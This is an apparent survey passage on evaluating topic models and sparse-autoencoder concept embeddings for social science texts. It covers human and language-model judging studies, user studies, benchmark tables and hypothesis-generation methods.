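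1. Read the topic's 15 top words and seven of its documents, and write a label.
2. Read seven more documents and rate how well each fits the label, from 1 to 5.
3. Rank those seven documents by how well they represent the category.

The first seven documents all had high topic shares but were not simply the seven highest. The most extreme documents can make a topic look narrower than it is. For example, a topic about gun control can seem to be about banning a particular rifle. The second seven covered the whole range of topic shares, including one document with a share near zero.

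Hoyle and colleagues fitted LDA, CTM and BERTopic to about 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 bill summaries, then drew eight of the 50 topics from each model for each collection. They recruited at least four crowdworkers with college degrees for each topic, and at least three remained after attention checks. The table gives the average agreement between judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

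| Collection | Model | Fit ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | LDA | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia | CTM | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Wikipedia | BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Bills | LDA | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Bills | CTM | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Bills | BERTopic | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The task itself was clear enough, since agreement rose to 0.80 for fit and 0.86 for ranking when Hoyle and colleagues built clusters from Wikipedia's category labels.

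LDA's lead on Wikipedia is uncertain. The standard deviation across CTM's eight Wikipedia topics was 0.30, which implies a standard error of about 0.11, so a gap of 0.16 between two models could easily be due to chance. In a pilot study with six Wikipedia topics per model, CTM did slightly better than LDA on fit (0.64 compared with 0.59). On the bills, the three models' fit ratings are too close to rank them. Hoyle and colleagues caution against comparing models by alpha, which can be low even for a good topic if the judges give nearly all its documents the same rating.

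Judges' agreement on one of BERTopic's topics from the bills was −0.16, worse than chance. The topic had the words "student", "school", "education", "leas", "higher" and "ihes", and judges' labels for it included "K-12 federal education legislation" and "High School Student Initiative". Their ratings for a bill about community colleges averaged 2.5 out of 5 and varied widely, presumably because judges who had named the topic after schools thought colleges didn't belong in it. Agreement was just as low on an LDA topic with the words "act", "funds", "year", "federal" and "fiscal".

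Hoyle and colleagues acknowledge that their judges were crowdworkers, not experts pursuing a research question. A specialist in education policy would recognise "leas" and "ihes" as local educational agencies and institutions of higher education, and would see that the topic covers colleges. The low agreement on bills may therefore overstate the problem for a research team.

#### Do people order documents as the models do?

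Hoyle and colleagues also used Kendall's τ to compare each judge's ratings with the model's scores for the same documents. τ is the proportion of document pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. Seven documents make 21 pairs, so if the rankings agree on 18 and disagree on 3, τ is (18 − 3)/21, or 0.71.

People generally agreed with each other more than with any of the models. LDA's scores matched their judgments best, followed by CTM's and then BERTopic's. For several BERTopic topics the correlation was negative, meaning that people tended to prefer the documents the model scored lower.

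One reason is that BERTopic assigns documents to clusters and only afterwards estimates how strongly each document relates to the other clusters. In its topic about horse and dog breeds, for example, the article on the Clumber Spaniel scored 1. The article on the Field Spaniel scored only 0.34, although judges rated its fit at 4.57 out of 5. LDA had a different problem, sometimes assigning a document entirely to one topic because no other topic fit it better.

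When Hoyle and colleagues reduced the scores to a yes or no for each document, BERTopic tended to agree with people better than the other two. BERTopic might therefore suit an analyst who wants to count articles about animal breeds, but one who wants topic shares for a regression, as Goel and colleagues did, has more reason to choose LDA.

BERTopic did well in the word intrusion test that Prouteau and colleagues ran, but these results show that its readable topic words did not guarantee a good match with the documents. The same was true of the cluster model of Bhatia and colleagues.

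Hoyle and colleagues conclude that LDA does at least as well as newer models, if not better. But they ran BERTopic with its default settings and its small default embedding model. They also cleaned the text before extracting topic words, which Grootendorst advises against, because they thought the topics looked better that way. A careful user might get better results from BERTopic. It is fair to conclude that LDA did at least as well on these two collections, but the evidence that it did better comes mainly from eight Wikipedia topics per model.

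### Language models as judges

Paying several people to read 14 documents for every topic is expensive, so Hoyle and colleagues gave the same task to six language models from 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote a label and rated the seven documents. To rank the documents, it compared them in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders in case it favoured whichever came first.

They then estimated how often a model's answers matched the other judges' answers at least as closely as a randomly chosen person's did. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 56% for fit and 68% for ranking on Wikipedia, and 65% and 71% on the bills. The best models were statistically indistinguishable from a human judge. Model size made a difference, as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored only 22% for fit on Wikipedia and 30% on the bills.

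The label a model writes can affect its later ratings. People labelled one CTM topic as baseball players, while GPT-4o mini called it "Major League Baseball Players and Achievements". The model then gave the article on Bobo Holloman, a little-known pitcher, a 3.2 for fit. Every person gave it a 5.

Choosing between topic models requires ranking whole topics from good to bad, which is a harder task. Hoyle and colleagues scored each topic by how well its document scores matched people's ratings, and did the same with ratings from language models. On Wikipedia, the best language model's ranking of topics had a τ of 0.48 with the human ranking, compared with −0.15 for NPMI, the usual coherence score. A single person's ranking had a τ of 0.41 with that of the others. On the bills, the best language model reached 0.34, NPMI 0.01 and a single person only 0.09. Language models are therefore much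 better guides to topic quality than coherence scores, but matching a single person is a low standard on specialised texts, where people's rankings agree little with each other.

Hoyle and colleagues also point out that their method replaces only one judge, while the best sign of a bad topic is disagreement among several. A single language model would have given the education topic one plausible label and applied it consistently, so nobody would have noticed that other readers disagreed about what the topic covered.

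Other methods also use language models to judge topics, but have less evidence from people to support them. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (Tan and D'Souza, 2025) uses a model to list the topic words that do not belong, the themes in a document that the topic words miss, and the topic words irrelevant to the document. These lists are more useful than a single score because an analyst can check each item. To test the method, Tan and D'Souza insert an unrelated word such as "Shakespeare" into a topic and check whether the model lists it. But the model passes even if it also lists other words, so a model that listed every word in the topic would pass.

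The risk is greater when language models judge topics that language models wrote. *LLM as Attention-Informed NTM and Topic Modeling as long-input Generation* (2025) reports that such topics had lower NPMI than those of conventional models, but that language models rated them higher on coherence, conciseness and informativeness. The models doing the rating may simply give higher ratings to prose like their own. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compares a language-model judge's ratings with people's, though for interpretive answers from five models rather than for topics. The judge's coherence scores correlated at 0.63 with people's ratings of accuracy and 0.67 with their ratings of nuance, but with only five models to compare, neither correlation was statistically significant.

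### Using topics to learn about a collection

Li and colleagues tested whether topics help people find out what a collection contains. They recruited 120 people and assigned 15 to each combination of four tools and two collections. The tools were LDA, TopicGPT, LLooM and their own program, BASS, which lets users write and edit the topics. Participants answered a set of questions from their own knowledge, then answered them again using the tool and a search box.

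One collection was the bill summaries. The questions about it required people to combine several documents, for example "What do policies about land use and wildlife have in common?" The other was 2,000 plot summaries about first contact with aliens, which a language model had written from 16 themes. These stories were new, so neither the participants nor the tools could have been exposed to them before.

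BASS starts with no topics. It shows the user a document with a summary and three labels suggested by a language model, and the user accepts or edits one of the labels or writes a new one. A classifier learns from these decisions, using LDA's topic shares and tf-idf weights, and applies the labels to the remaining documents. It also chooses which document to show next, so users need to label only about 50 documents.

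#### What people learned

Li and colleagues measured how similar the answers were to reference answers, using the cosine between their embeddings. Answers improved with all four tools. They found a significant difference between tools on the science fiction but not on the bills. They also measured how similar answers from users of the same tool were to each other, and found no significant differences between tools.

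Everyone had the search box the second time, and Li and colleagues report no group that used it alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the search box rather than the topics. Copying topic descriptions can also raise the cosine score. After using the tools on the bills, 13% of TopicGPT users, 7% of BASS users and 5% of LLooM users repeated topic descriptions word for word. Li and colleagues note that copying labels made answers more consistent but did not show that anyone had understood the bills.

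Human preferences are more informative. Three people compared pairs of answers to the same question without knowing which tools had produced them. They followed a scoring guide that gave low marks for repeating a topic name, middling ones for relying on a single document, and the highest for combining several. Agreement was good, with an alpha of 0.73 for the bills and 0.76 for the science fiction. Li and colleagues turned the choices into a strength s for each tool with the Bradley–Terry model:

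P(an answer from tool i beats one from tool j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

If one tool has twice the strength of another, its users should win two comparisons out of three.

BASS came first on both collections. Users of all three tools that involve language models wrote better answers than LDA users on the bills, but TopicGPT users did not on the science fiction.

#### When the topics are too general

For the 2,000 alien stories, TopicGPT produced one main topic, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics: non-human intelligence, communication between species, and ethical and moral implications. These labels are readable, but they apply to nearly every story about aliens, so they don't help anyone find a particular group of stories. TopicGPT also produced a topic on agricultural policy for a set of mathematics problems. Li and colleagues attribute such errors to its rigid prompts.

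LLooM produced more specific topics, but users found that it put documents in the wrong ones. For instance, it placed a proposal about Medicaid under environmental efforts. It also had trouble handling more than about 2,000 documents.

By contrast, LDA users complained about the effort of reading word lists. Some found them confusing, and "bank" and "banks" could appear in the same topic. Others liked being free to name the topics themselves. LDA users were less satisfied with their topics, although their answers scored about as well on the automatic measures.

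Li and colleagues also checked how well each tool sorted documents into the known categories:

| Collection and score | LDA | TopicGPT | LLooM | BASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills, purity | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Bills, adjusted Rand index | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Bills, mutual information | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Science fiction, purity | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Science fiction, adjusted Rand index | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
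| Science fiction, mutual information | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

Purity is high when documents in the same topic share a category, but having many small topics can inflate it. The adjusted Rand index measures whether pairs of documents that share a category also share a topic, corrected for chance. Mutual information measures how much a document's topic reveals about its category. All three are close to 1 for a perfect match.

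LDA beat both of the fully automatic language-model tools on every score. This seems to contradict Pham and colleagues, who found TopicGPT ahead of LDA on the same kind of bill summaries. This may be partly because Pham and colleagues' version of purity also penalises a model for splitting a category across topics, while the ordinary version, which Li and colleagues describe, does not. Pham and colleagues also gave LDA the same number of topics as TopicGPT, whereas in the later study LDA had 65, and TopicGPT had 73 for the bills and only four for the science fiction.

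LDA scored better than TopicGPT at sorting the bills, but the answers its users wrote were judged less convincing. A well-written description helps someone explain what a collection is about, even if the model has assigned many documents wrongly. Accurate assignments matter more to someone who plans to count those documents.

#### What the language model already knew

Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to list likely topics for each collection without showing it any documents. For the bills, it listed 20 topics, including agriculture, health care and taxation, and almost all matched the official categories. For the science fiction, at most two of its topics matched.

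A sensible list of topics for congressional bills is therefore no evidence that a language model found them in the documents. This weakens the case for TopicGPT on familiar material, which Pham and colleagues used for their main tests. Political scientists could run the same check on their own collections before using such a tool. If the model can guess most of the topics in advance, they have to rely on its document assignments and quotations to learn whether those topics describe their texts.

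#### What editing adds

Letting users write and edit topics helped most where the language model had the least knowledge of the material. BASS users accepted 93% of the model's suggestions on the bills, but only 62% on the science fiction. Li and colleagues think writing and editing topics has limited benefit for the bills, and a fully automatic tool could save users much of the effort.

BASS users complained about that effort and did not know when to stop labelling. They also read documents to label them, while the other participants received finished topics. BASS users may therefore have given better answers partly because they read more. To separate the effect of reading from that of BASS itself, a study could have LDA users read and label 50 documents as well.

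Li and colleagues estimate the costs for 10,000 documents as follows:

| Tool | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 5 minutes | Free |
| LLooM | 30 minutes | $40 |
| TopicGPT | 9 hours | $65 |
| BASS | About an hour of a person's time | $30, including $20 for the person |

The study had only 15 people in each group, and the tool that did best was the researchers' own, although the people comparing answers did not know which tool had produced them. Participants who worked with the bills had a background in social science, and those who worked with the science fiction had one in English literature, so they represent researchers better than ordinary crowdworkers would. But they had less than an hour, and somebody else chose their questions. A researcher who spends months on a collection can learn to read LDA's word lists, so the early confusion that users reported would matter less to her.

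### Comparisons from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated either user study with the language models of 2026. Several newer comparisons test the same types of model on social science texts, but with fewer judges or none.

In *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic*, Jiang, Liu and Fisher (2026) used 14,238 answers from American childcare providers about the biggest challenges their families faced. The answers averaged 16 words, and about a third had five words or fewer, which leaves a model based on word counts with little data per answer.

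BERTopic had higher coherence than the structural topic model (0.09 compared with −0.08), and its score rose to 0.12 when Jiang and colleagues added the survey question to each answer before embedding it. They also found BERTopic's topics clearer. This was their own reading and not a blind test, but the contrast is plain from the word lists they print. One BERTopic topic had the words "rent", "housing" and "repairs", while a topic from the structural model mixed "financial", "covid", "dont" and "government".

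BERTopic's clearer topics left out between 27% and 41% of the answers because they did not fit any dense group. An estimate of how many providers worry about housing would ignore more than a quarter of them, who may differ from the rest. The structural model gives every answer it can use a share of each topic. It also estimates the uncertainty in comparisons between groups, whereas Jiang and colleagues consider such comparisons in BERTopic mainly descriptive. They suggest using BERTopic to discover topics and the structural model to test hypotheses about them.

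*ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) uses LDA rather than BERTopic for its main analysis of Reddit discussions about AI in education. LDA produced 17 usable themes, including the redesign of assessments and research ethics. BERTopic merged several of these into broader clusters or left their posts out, and it missed four of LDA's topics entirely. But it found a group of posts about law school in which "LLM" meant a Master of Laws degree, not a large language model. LDA, which works from word counts, could not make that distinction.

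Automatic scores from 2026 are more favourable to BERTopic. Meneghini ran LDA, CTM and BERTopic on four collections, three of which had known categories, and BERTopic matched those categories best in all three. On newsgroup posts, its mutual information score was 0.49, compared with 0.23 for CTM and 0.15 for LDA. In an earlier simulation by Li and colleagues with bills, Wikipedia articles and science fiction, LDA generally did best and BERTopic usually lagged behind. BERTopic has mostly done better on informal posts and short answers, and LDA on longer, edited texts. Document type is therefore a likely explanation for the conflicting results, but the studies also differ in software and settings.

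One newer study, *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026), had two experts judge whether the assigned theme matched each of 1,000 posts from X and Bluesky. They agreed well (kappa 0.82) and accepted about 90% of the language models' assignments on Bluesky, a higher share than for LDA or BERTopic. But a yes-or-no question about fit cannot identify themes that are too general; for example, "Science and Technology" would have passed for most of the alien stories. LDA also had only five topics for Bluesky and ten for X, which made a close match less likely for any post.

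This study used language models from 2024, and Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, from the same year. Stronger models have since replaced them and would probably follow instructions better, misfile fewer Medicaid proposals under the environment, and avoid errors such as producing a farm policy topic for a set of mathematics problems. Some of the weaknesses come from the procedure, however. *TopicMerge* (2026) notes that methods such as TopicGPT keep costs down by having the model assess pieces of text, often single documents, in isolation from the rest of the collection. A model that processes one alien story at a time cannot detect that "non-human intelligence" describes all the others as well. Models that process many documents at once could detect this, and in the 2025 study of topics written from long inputs, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on most measures.

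Better models will not settle the comparison between LDA, CTM and BERTopic, because none of these methods uses a language model to write topics, and Jiang and colleagues found that a larger embedding model did not by itself improve BERTopic's coherence. Better models also will not remove the problem of prior knowledge. A model trained on more text can predict the topics of more collections without access to the documents, so a plausible list from a 2026 model may be even weaker evidence that the list describes the documents.

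## Turning dense embeddings into named concepts: benchmarks and applied studies

BERTopic groups documents by their embeddings, but an analyst reads only the words that describe each group. Some researchers have tried to make the embeddings themselves readable by rewriting each vector as a combination of parts that people can name.

### Vectors built from shared directions

Foulds (2018), in *Mixed Membership Word Embeddings for Computational Social Science*, suggested two reasons why social scientists still preferred topic models at the time. Embeddings seemed to need huge collections, and they were hard to interpret. His model gives a vector to each topic instead of each word. Every word has its own mixture of topics, and its vector is the weighted average of the topics' vectors:

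v(w) = Σₖ θ(w,k) × v(k)

Here θ gives the topic shares of a word, rather than those of a document as in LDA. Suppose a topic about closing institutions has the vector (1, 0) and a topic about elections has the vector (0, 1). If "close" belongs 60% to the first topic and 40% to the second, its vector is (0.6, 0.4). The surrounding words then adjust the weights for each occurrence. If the words around "close" in "close the college" are 15 times as likely under the first topic, that topic's weight rises to 96% and the vector becomes (0.96, 0.04).

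Because words share the topic vectors, the model has fewer vectors to learn and can be trained on less text. This is useful because vectors trained on general text can miss how specialists use a word. The words closest to "learning" included "reinforcement", "policy" and "algorithms" in vectors trained on papers from a machine learning conference, but "teaching" and "kinesthetic_learning" in the Google News vectors.

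Foulds tested how well the model could predict which words appear near a given word. On the conference papers, it scored 0.062, compared with 0.038 for ordinary skip-gram vectors (1 would mean always ranking the right word first). The gain came from using the rest of the context to choose among topics, since the model scored 0.037 without that context. But the new vectors were worse than skip-gram vectors at classifying documents in all three collections, and tf-idf beat both. Foulds says this is because vectors for topics lose some detail about individual words. His evidence that the topics are interpretable is his own reading of them. For example, he found that George W. Bush's State of the Union addresses were close to a topic with the words "weapons" and "war".

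Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues (2022) applied a related idea to reports of violent deaths. In an ordinary word embedding, they looked for a shared set of directions, which they called discourse atoms, such that each word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of only a few atoms. For instance, the vector for "nurses" might be roughly 0.7 times an atom for hospitals plus 0.5 times an atom for occupations. An analyst can interpret an atom from the words nearest to it, much as she would interpret a topic from its topic words.

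### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find the weights for a new vector, sparse coding has to search for the best combination of directions each time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a formula that computes the weights in one step. For a vector x, it calculates

a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

The first line is the encoder. It turns x into a list of SAE units, a, and σ sets negative values to zero. The second line is the decoder, which computes x̂, an approximation of x, from the units. Each column of W₂ is one unit's direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the active units' directions plus a constant.

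Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the rebuilt vector close to the original while keeping most units at zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe two common ways to keep most units at zero. One adds the penalty used in sparse coding, λ times the sum of the units' absolute values. The other, TopK, keeps the k largest units for each vector and sets the rest to zero.

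Here is an invented SAE with three units for a vector of two numbers, x = (0.9, 0.2). For simplicity, the encoder multiplies x by each unit's direction and subtracts 0.1:

| Unit | Direction | Score | Value of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher education | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Health care | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Farming | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.8 | 0 |

The rebuilt vector is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.1), with a squared error of 0.02. If TopK allowed only one active unit, the health care unit would also be zero and the error would rise to 0.05. Fewer active units make a vector easier to read but lose more of its information.

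#### From words to whole texts

Subramanian and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on one vector per word. Many newer autoencoders use the vectors that a language model computes for each token, so a text of 300 tokens produces 300 lists of units, which the analyst has to combine.

The choice of method affects what the final numbers mean. Suppose a health care unit responds to "nurses" and "hospital". The invented speech about student loans contains one of these words once, while the invented speech about rural hospitals, from the table of word counts, contains them eight times.

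- Max pooling takes a unit's highest value on any token. The two speeches could have similar values.
- A yes-or-no indicator is 1 if the unit responds to any token. Both speeches score 1.
- A count adds up the tokens on which the unit responds strongly. The speeches could score 1 and 8.

With either of the first two methods, a passing mention can count as much as a speech devoted to the subject. A longer text also has more chances to activate a given unit. But with all three methods, a reader can find the exact tokens that activated a unit, which she cannot do with a coordinate of an ordinary sentence embedding.

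#### From units to descriptions

Training produces numbered units without names. To name a unit, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, show a language model ten random phrases that activate it and ten random phrases that do not, then ask what the first ten have in common. The answer, such as "mentions of dogs", becomes the unit's concept description. Other researchers use the phrases that activate the unit most strongly, or check several candidate descriptions against further texts.

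Like a topic label, a unit's name is added afterwards and may not fit. But a language model can label tens of thousands of units, far more than any team would label by hand.

#### Asking questions instead

An analyst can also build an embedding from yes-or-no questions, as Benara and colleagues proposed in *Crafting interpretable embeddings by asking LLMs questions* (2024). For the speech about student loans, the questions might include "Does the text mention a college?" and "Does the speaker support the rule?" A language model's answers, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, become the coordinates, so each coordinate has a clear meaning from the start.

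The drawbacks are cost and coverage. Asking 5,000 questions about each of 1,000 survey answers produces five million responses, and somebody has to write the questions or take them from an existing list. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) mentions Wikipedia's categories as one possible list and describes the resulting measurements as very rich but expensive.

### Comparing SAE units with dense embeddings

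Jiang and colleagues' study, first released in December 2025, used an existing SAE with 65,536 units, 61,521 of which had descriptions available. Goodfire had trained the SAE on vectors that the language model Llama 3.3 70B produced while processing chatbot conversations. Jiang and colleagues used max pooling to get one row of numbers for each text.

#### Finding differences between collections

To compare two collections, the researchers calculated the share of texts in each collection that activated a given unit, then looked at the units with the largest gaps. They first tested this method on known differences, using film descriptions from different genres and chatbot answers written in different tones. A language model compared the descriptions of the top five units with the known difference, scoring each 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related description and 0 for an unrelated one. The average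 score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

These scores can include quite loose matches. An average of 0.75 could mean that half the descriptions matched and the rest were only related. For an "organized" tone, one of the top units was described as "Q/A transition points in educational content", which an analyst who did not already know the answer might struggle to interpret.

They then compared answers from different chatbots to the same questions. The baseline was a language model that proposed differences between pairs of answers and then combined its proposals. Generating hypotheses this way cost two to eight times as much as using the SAE. The SAE is cheaper partly because, once an analyst has the units for each collection, she can compare any two collections without processing the texts again. A second language model checked the proposed differences and found larger gaps, on average,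 for the SAE's hypotheses.

#### Finding concepts that occur together

Jiang and colleagues also used NPMI, the formula behind many coherence scores, to look for pairs of units that appear in the same texts. They kept only pairs with dissimilar descriptions, to exclude obvious ones such as "dog" and "pet".

One test added ten artificial texts to 990 ordinary ones. Some of the ten were in Croatian with many emojis, and others were conservative opinions about economics in an academic tone. The units revealed these combinations. A language model that processed the whole collection found them when the texts were in some orders but missed them in others.

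In 5,000 real internet comments, units for offensive language occurred together with units for race, gender and religion. A social scientist could start from a pattern like this but would have to read the comments to learn whether people were insulting a group or objecting to an insult.

#### Clustering by something other than subject

Clustering dense embeddings tends to group texts by subject matter, which doesn't help a researcher who wants to group speeches by tone. With an SAE, the researcher can keep only the units whose descriptions relate to tone and cluster the speeches on those.

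Jiang and colleagues tried this on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They wanted to group the solutions by style of reasoning, so they kept the 500 units whose descriptions were closest to "step by step reasoning". One of the embeddings they compared it with accepts written instructions, and they told it to represent reasoning style. To check the groups, they had a language model assign each solution to a group using only the groups' descriptions:

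| Embedding | Groups | Solutions assigned to the right group |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Time and distance; money; counting objects | 42%, 94%, 98% |
| Dense, with instructions | Time; money; counting objects | 52%, 98%, 88% |
| SAE units about reasoning | "First" and "then"; "so" and "since"; direct solutions | 75%, 55%, 73% |

Only the SAE grouped the solutions by how people had written them, although these groups were less distinct than most of those based on subject. In a test with 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style, the SAE also separated each characteristic more precisely than the dense embeddings, which always grouped the paragraphs by topic.

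#### Searching for a property

Dense embeddings have a similar limitation in searches. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", the dense embedding returned a text about repetitive loops, while the SAE returned a text that repeated itself ("de la peur et de la peur et").

The study compared search methods on six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries each, and used a language model to decide which texts were relevant. Overall, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) did as well as the dense embeddings or better, and combining it with the best of them did better than either alone. Its advantage was clearest on chatbot conversations and similar material, which resembled its training data, so results could be weaker for parliamentary speeches or court opinions.

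Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that SAE units are not designed to measure overall similarity and require more computation than a dense embedding. The version they used accepted at most 2,048 tokens, so it could not have processed a long speech in one piece.

### Finding concepts that predict an outcome

Social scientists often have an outcome in mind, such as a speaker's party or the number of clicks on a headline, and want to know which features of the text go with it. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a method called HypotheSAEs for this. It has three steps:

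1. Embed every text with an ordinary embedding model, then train a small SAE on those embeddings, with about a thousand units.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the units, with a penalty that removes all but a chosen number of them, such as 20.
3. Have a language model describe each remaining unit from texts that activate it strongly and weakly.

Each description is a hypothesis, such as "Republicans discuss illegal immigration more". To test it, a second language model marks which texts in a separate set fit the description, and a regression shows whether the marks predict the outcome. The test therefore uses the description, not the unit it came from.

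A unit may predict party well even though its description does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart the two can be. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the difference in its average between texts with and without a feature. Then

|S(description) − S(unit)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m measures how well the description fits. It is the smaller of two shares: the share of texts activating the unit that also fit the description, and the share of texts fitting the description that also activate the unit. q is the smaller of the share of texts that do not activate the unit and the share that do not fit the description.

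Suppose speeches that activate a unit are 20 percentage points more likely to come from Republicans, and q is 0.95. If m is 0.9, the gap for the description must be between about 9 and 31 points. If m is 0.7, the gap could differ from 20 by up to 32 points, so the description might not predict party at all. The separate test matters because the guarantee is useful only when the description fits very well.

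#### Speeches and headlines

Movva and colleagues generated 20 hypotheses for each of three collections: speeches from the 2005–07 US Congress, pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy tested on its readers, and restaurant reviews. They compared HypotheSAEs with BERTopic and with two methods that rely more heavily on language models. All the methods used language models from 2024.

| Method | Significant hypotheses, out of 60 | Time for the speeches | Cost for the speeches |
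|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 24 | 15 hours | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 23 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 10 hours | $11.02 |

The two expensive methods used only 20,000 of the 114,000 training speeches, because their costs rise with every text a language model has to process. HypotheSAEs uses a language model only to describe and check the selected units.

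The team also compared their results for the speeches with a well-known list of 300 phrases that distinguish the parties. Predictions based on the phrases ranked a random Republican speech above a random Democratic one 61% of the time. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run raised this to 74%, and 28 of the 33 still predicted party after controlling for the phrases.

The hypotheses can also be easier to interpret than the phrases. For example, "oil companies" is listed as a Democratic phrase, but a reader cannot tell whether Democrats praised or attacked the companies. The corresponding hypothesis was "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

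Headlines that referred to surprise tended to get more clicks, and those that asked the reader a direct question tended to get fewer. Each hypothesis was a weak predictor by itself. The best ones picked the more popular of two headlines about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results also depend on whether a language model labeled the texts correctly.

#### Later versions

A concept can predict party for uninteresting reasons. If Republicans represent more farming districts, "mentions wheat prices" will predict party even if legislators from similar districts talk alike. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the second step so that the researcher can supply characteristics such as district type, and the regression selects units that still predict the outcome after accounting for them.

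*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) introduces ExperiGen, which found more valid hypotheses than HypotheSAEs at every collection size tested. Its computing needs grew with collection size at a rate similar to HypotheSAEs', so methods that rely on language models no longer necessarily need far more computing for large collections.

### Topic models made of concepts

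SAE units can also replace words in a topic model. In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) count how many tokens in each document activate each unit above the 80th percentile of that unit's non-zero values. They then run LDA on these counts as if the units were words. Each document still gets a share of every topic, but a topic is now a distribution over units, and an analyst interprets it by reading the units' descriptions. Zheng and colleagues call these mechanistic topic models, and also build similar versions of BERTopic and the Embedded Topic Model.

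Their example is Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America". Ordinary LDA and the new version both assigned it a religious topic. LDA's other two main topics for the poem were general poetic themes, while the new version's were history and civic life, and race and cultural identity.

#### Choosing between two sets of topics

Coherence scores cannot fairly compare topics made of words with topics made of descriptions, so Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a document and the main topics that two topic models had assigned to it, and asked which set captured the document better. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which rescale Bradley–Terry strengths so that a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

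This test covered eight collections, with the topics shown once as lists and once as one-sentence summaries. The SAE version beat its word-based counterpart in 42 of 48 comparisons. Its advantage was largest on poems, creative writing and short Reddit comments.

The SAE version did worst on summaries of bills in the US Congress, the collection closest to political science. When topics were shown as lists, ordinary LDA scored 1763 and the SAE version 1571, which implies that LDA would win about three comparisons in four. Zheng and colleagues think the language model judged the SAE descriptions to be less specific than LDA's keywords. When topics were shown as summaries, the SAE version scored slightly higher than LDA, 1638 to 1578.

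The two models also produced much the same topics for the bills, where more than 70% of the SAE topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 with an LDA topic across documents. Hardly any did for the poems and Reddit comments. A researcher who studies legislation therefore has little reason to switch from LDA, but one who studies short or figurative texts might use an SAE to find topics that LDA misses.

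Language models may favour topics written as prose, so Zheng and colleagues had 68 people make similar choices for Wikipedia articles and poems. Across models, rank correlations between the human and automatic ratings ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The SAE versions came first in three of the four conditions, and the fourth had no clear winner. The participants did not judge the bills, so the study doesn't show whether they would also have preferred LDA there.

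### From survey answers to tested concepts

HypotheSAEs needs enough texts to train an SAE, but many surveys and experiments have only a few hundred answers. Carlson's framework for economics, revised in November 2026, uses a pretrained SAE. It also tests every concept instead of selecting those that predict an outcome, because selection might discard a concept that a treatment strongly affects.

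Andre and colleagues ran an experiment on how American households explain the inflation of 2021 and 2022. A third of the participants read an expert explanation about pent-up demand after the pandemic, a third read one about energy, and the rest read neither. The next day, all of them explained the inflation in their own words, and the researchers coded the answers by hand for 16 explanations. Participants who had read about pent-up demand were 37.8 percentage points more likely to mention it than those who had read neither explanation, and 7.9 points less likely to mention an energy crisis.

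Carlson first turns each answer into a row of yes-or-no indicators, one for each unit of an SAE trained on a Gemma language model. An indicator is 1 if its unit responds to any token in the answer. After setting aside some answers for checking descriptions and dropping the units that never varied, he had 758 answers and 5,420 concepts.

The second step is to decide what to estimate for each concept. In a simple experiment, this could be the difference in how often treated and untreated participants mention it. If 24% of treated participants mention greed and 8% of the others do, the estimate is 16 percentage points. Here Carlson used a regression with the same control variables as the original study.

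#### Testing thousands of concepts at once

The third step deals with false findings that arise by chance. Carlson gives the example of 10,000 concepts, of which a treatment affects only 100. Even if an ordinary test at the 5% level finds all 100, it will also select about 495 of the 9,900 unaffected concepts, so 83% of the findings will be false.

The strictest remedy keeps the probability of even one false finding below 5%. Carlson usually keeps the probability of five or more false findings below 5% instead, which detects more real effects.

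To set the threshold, he simulates how large differences can get by chance. For each concept j, he calculates

Sⱼ = (1/√n) × Σᵢ ξᵢ × (Xᵢⱼ − X̄ⱼ)

Here Xᵢⱼ is participant i's contribution to the estimate for concept j, X̄ⱼ is the average contribution, and ξᵢ is a random number drawn from a normal distribution. Each participant's random number is the same for every concept, so concepts that tend to appear together also vary together in the simulation. Carlson runs many simulations, records the fifth-largest absolute value of Sⱼ in each, and sets the threshold at the level this value exceeds in only 5% of them. He then repeats the test on the remaining concepts with an updated threshold until no more pass.

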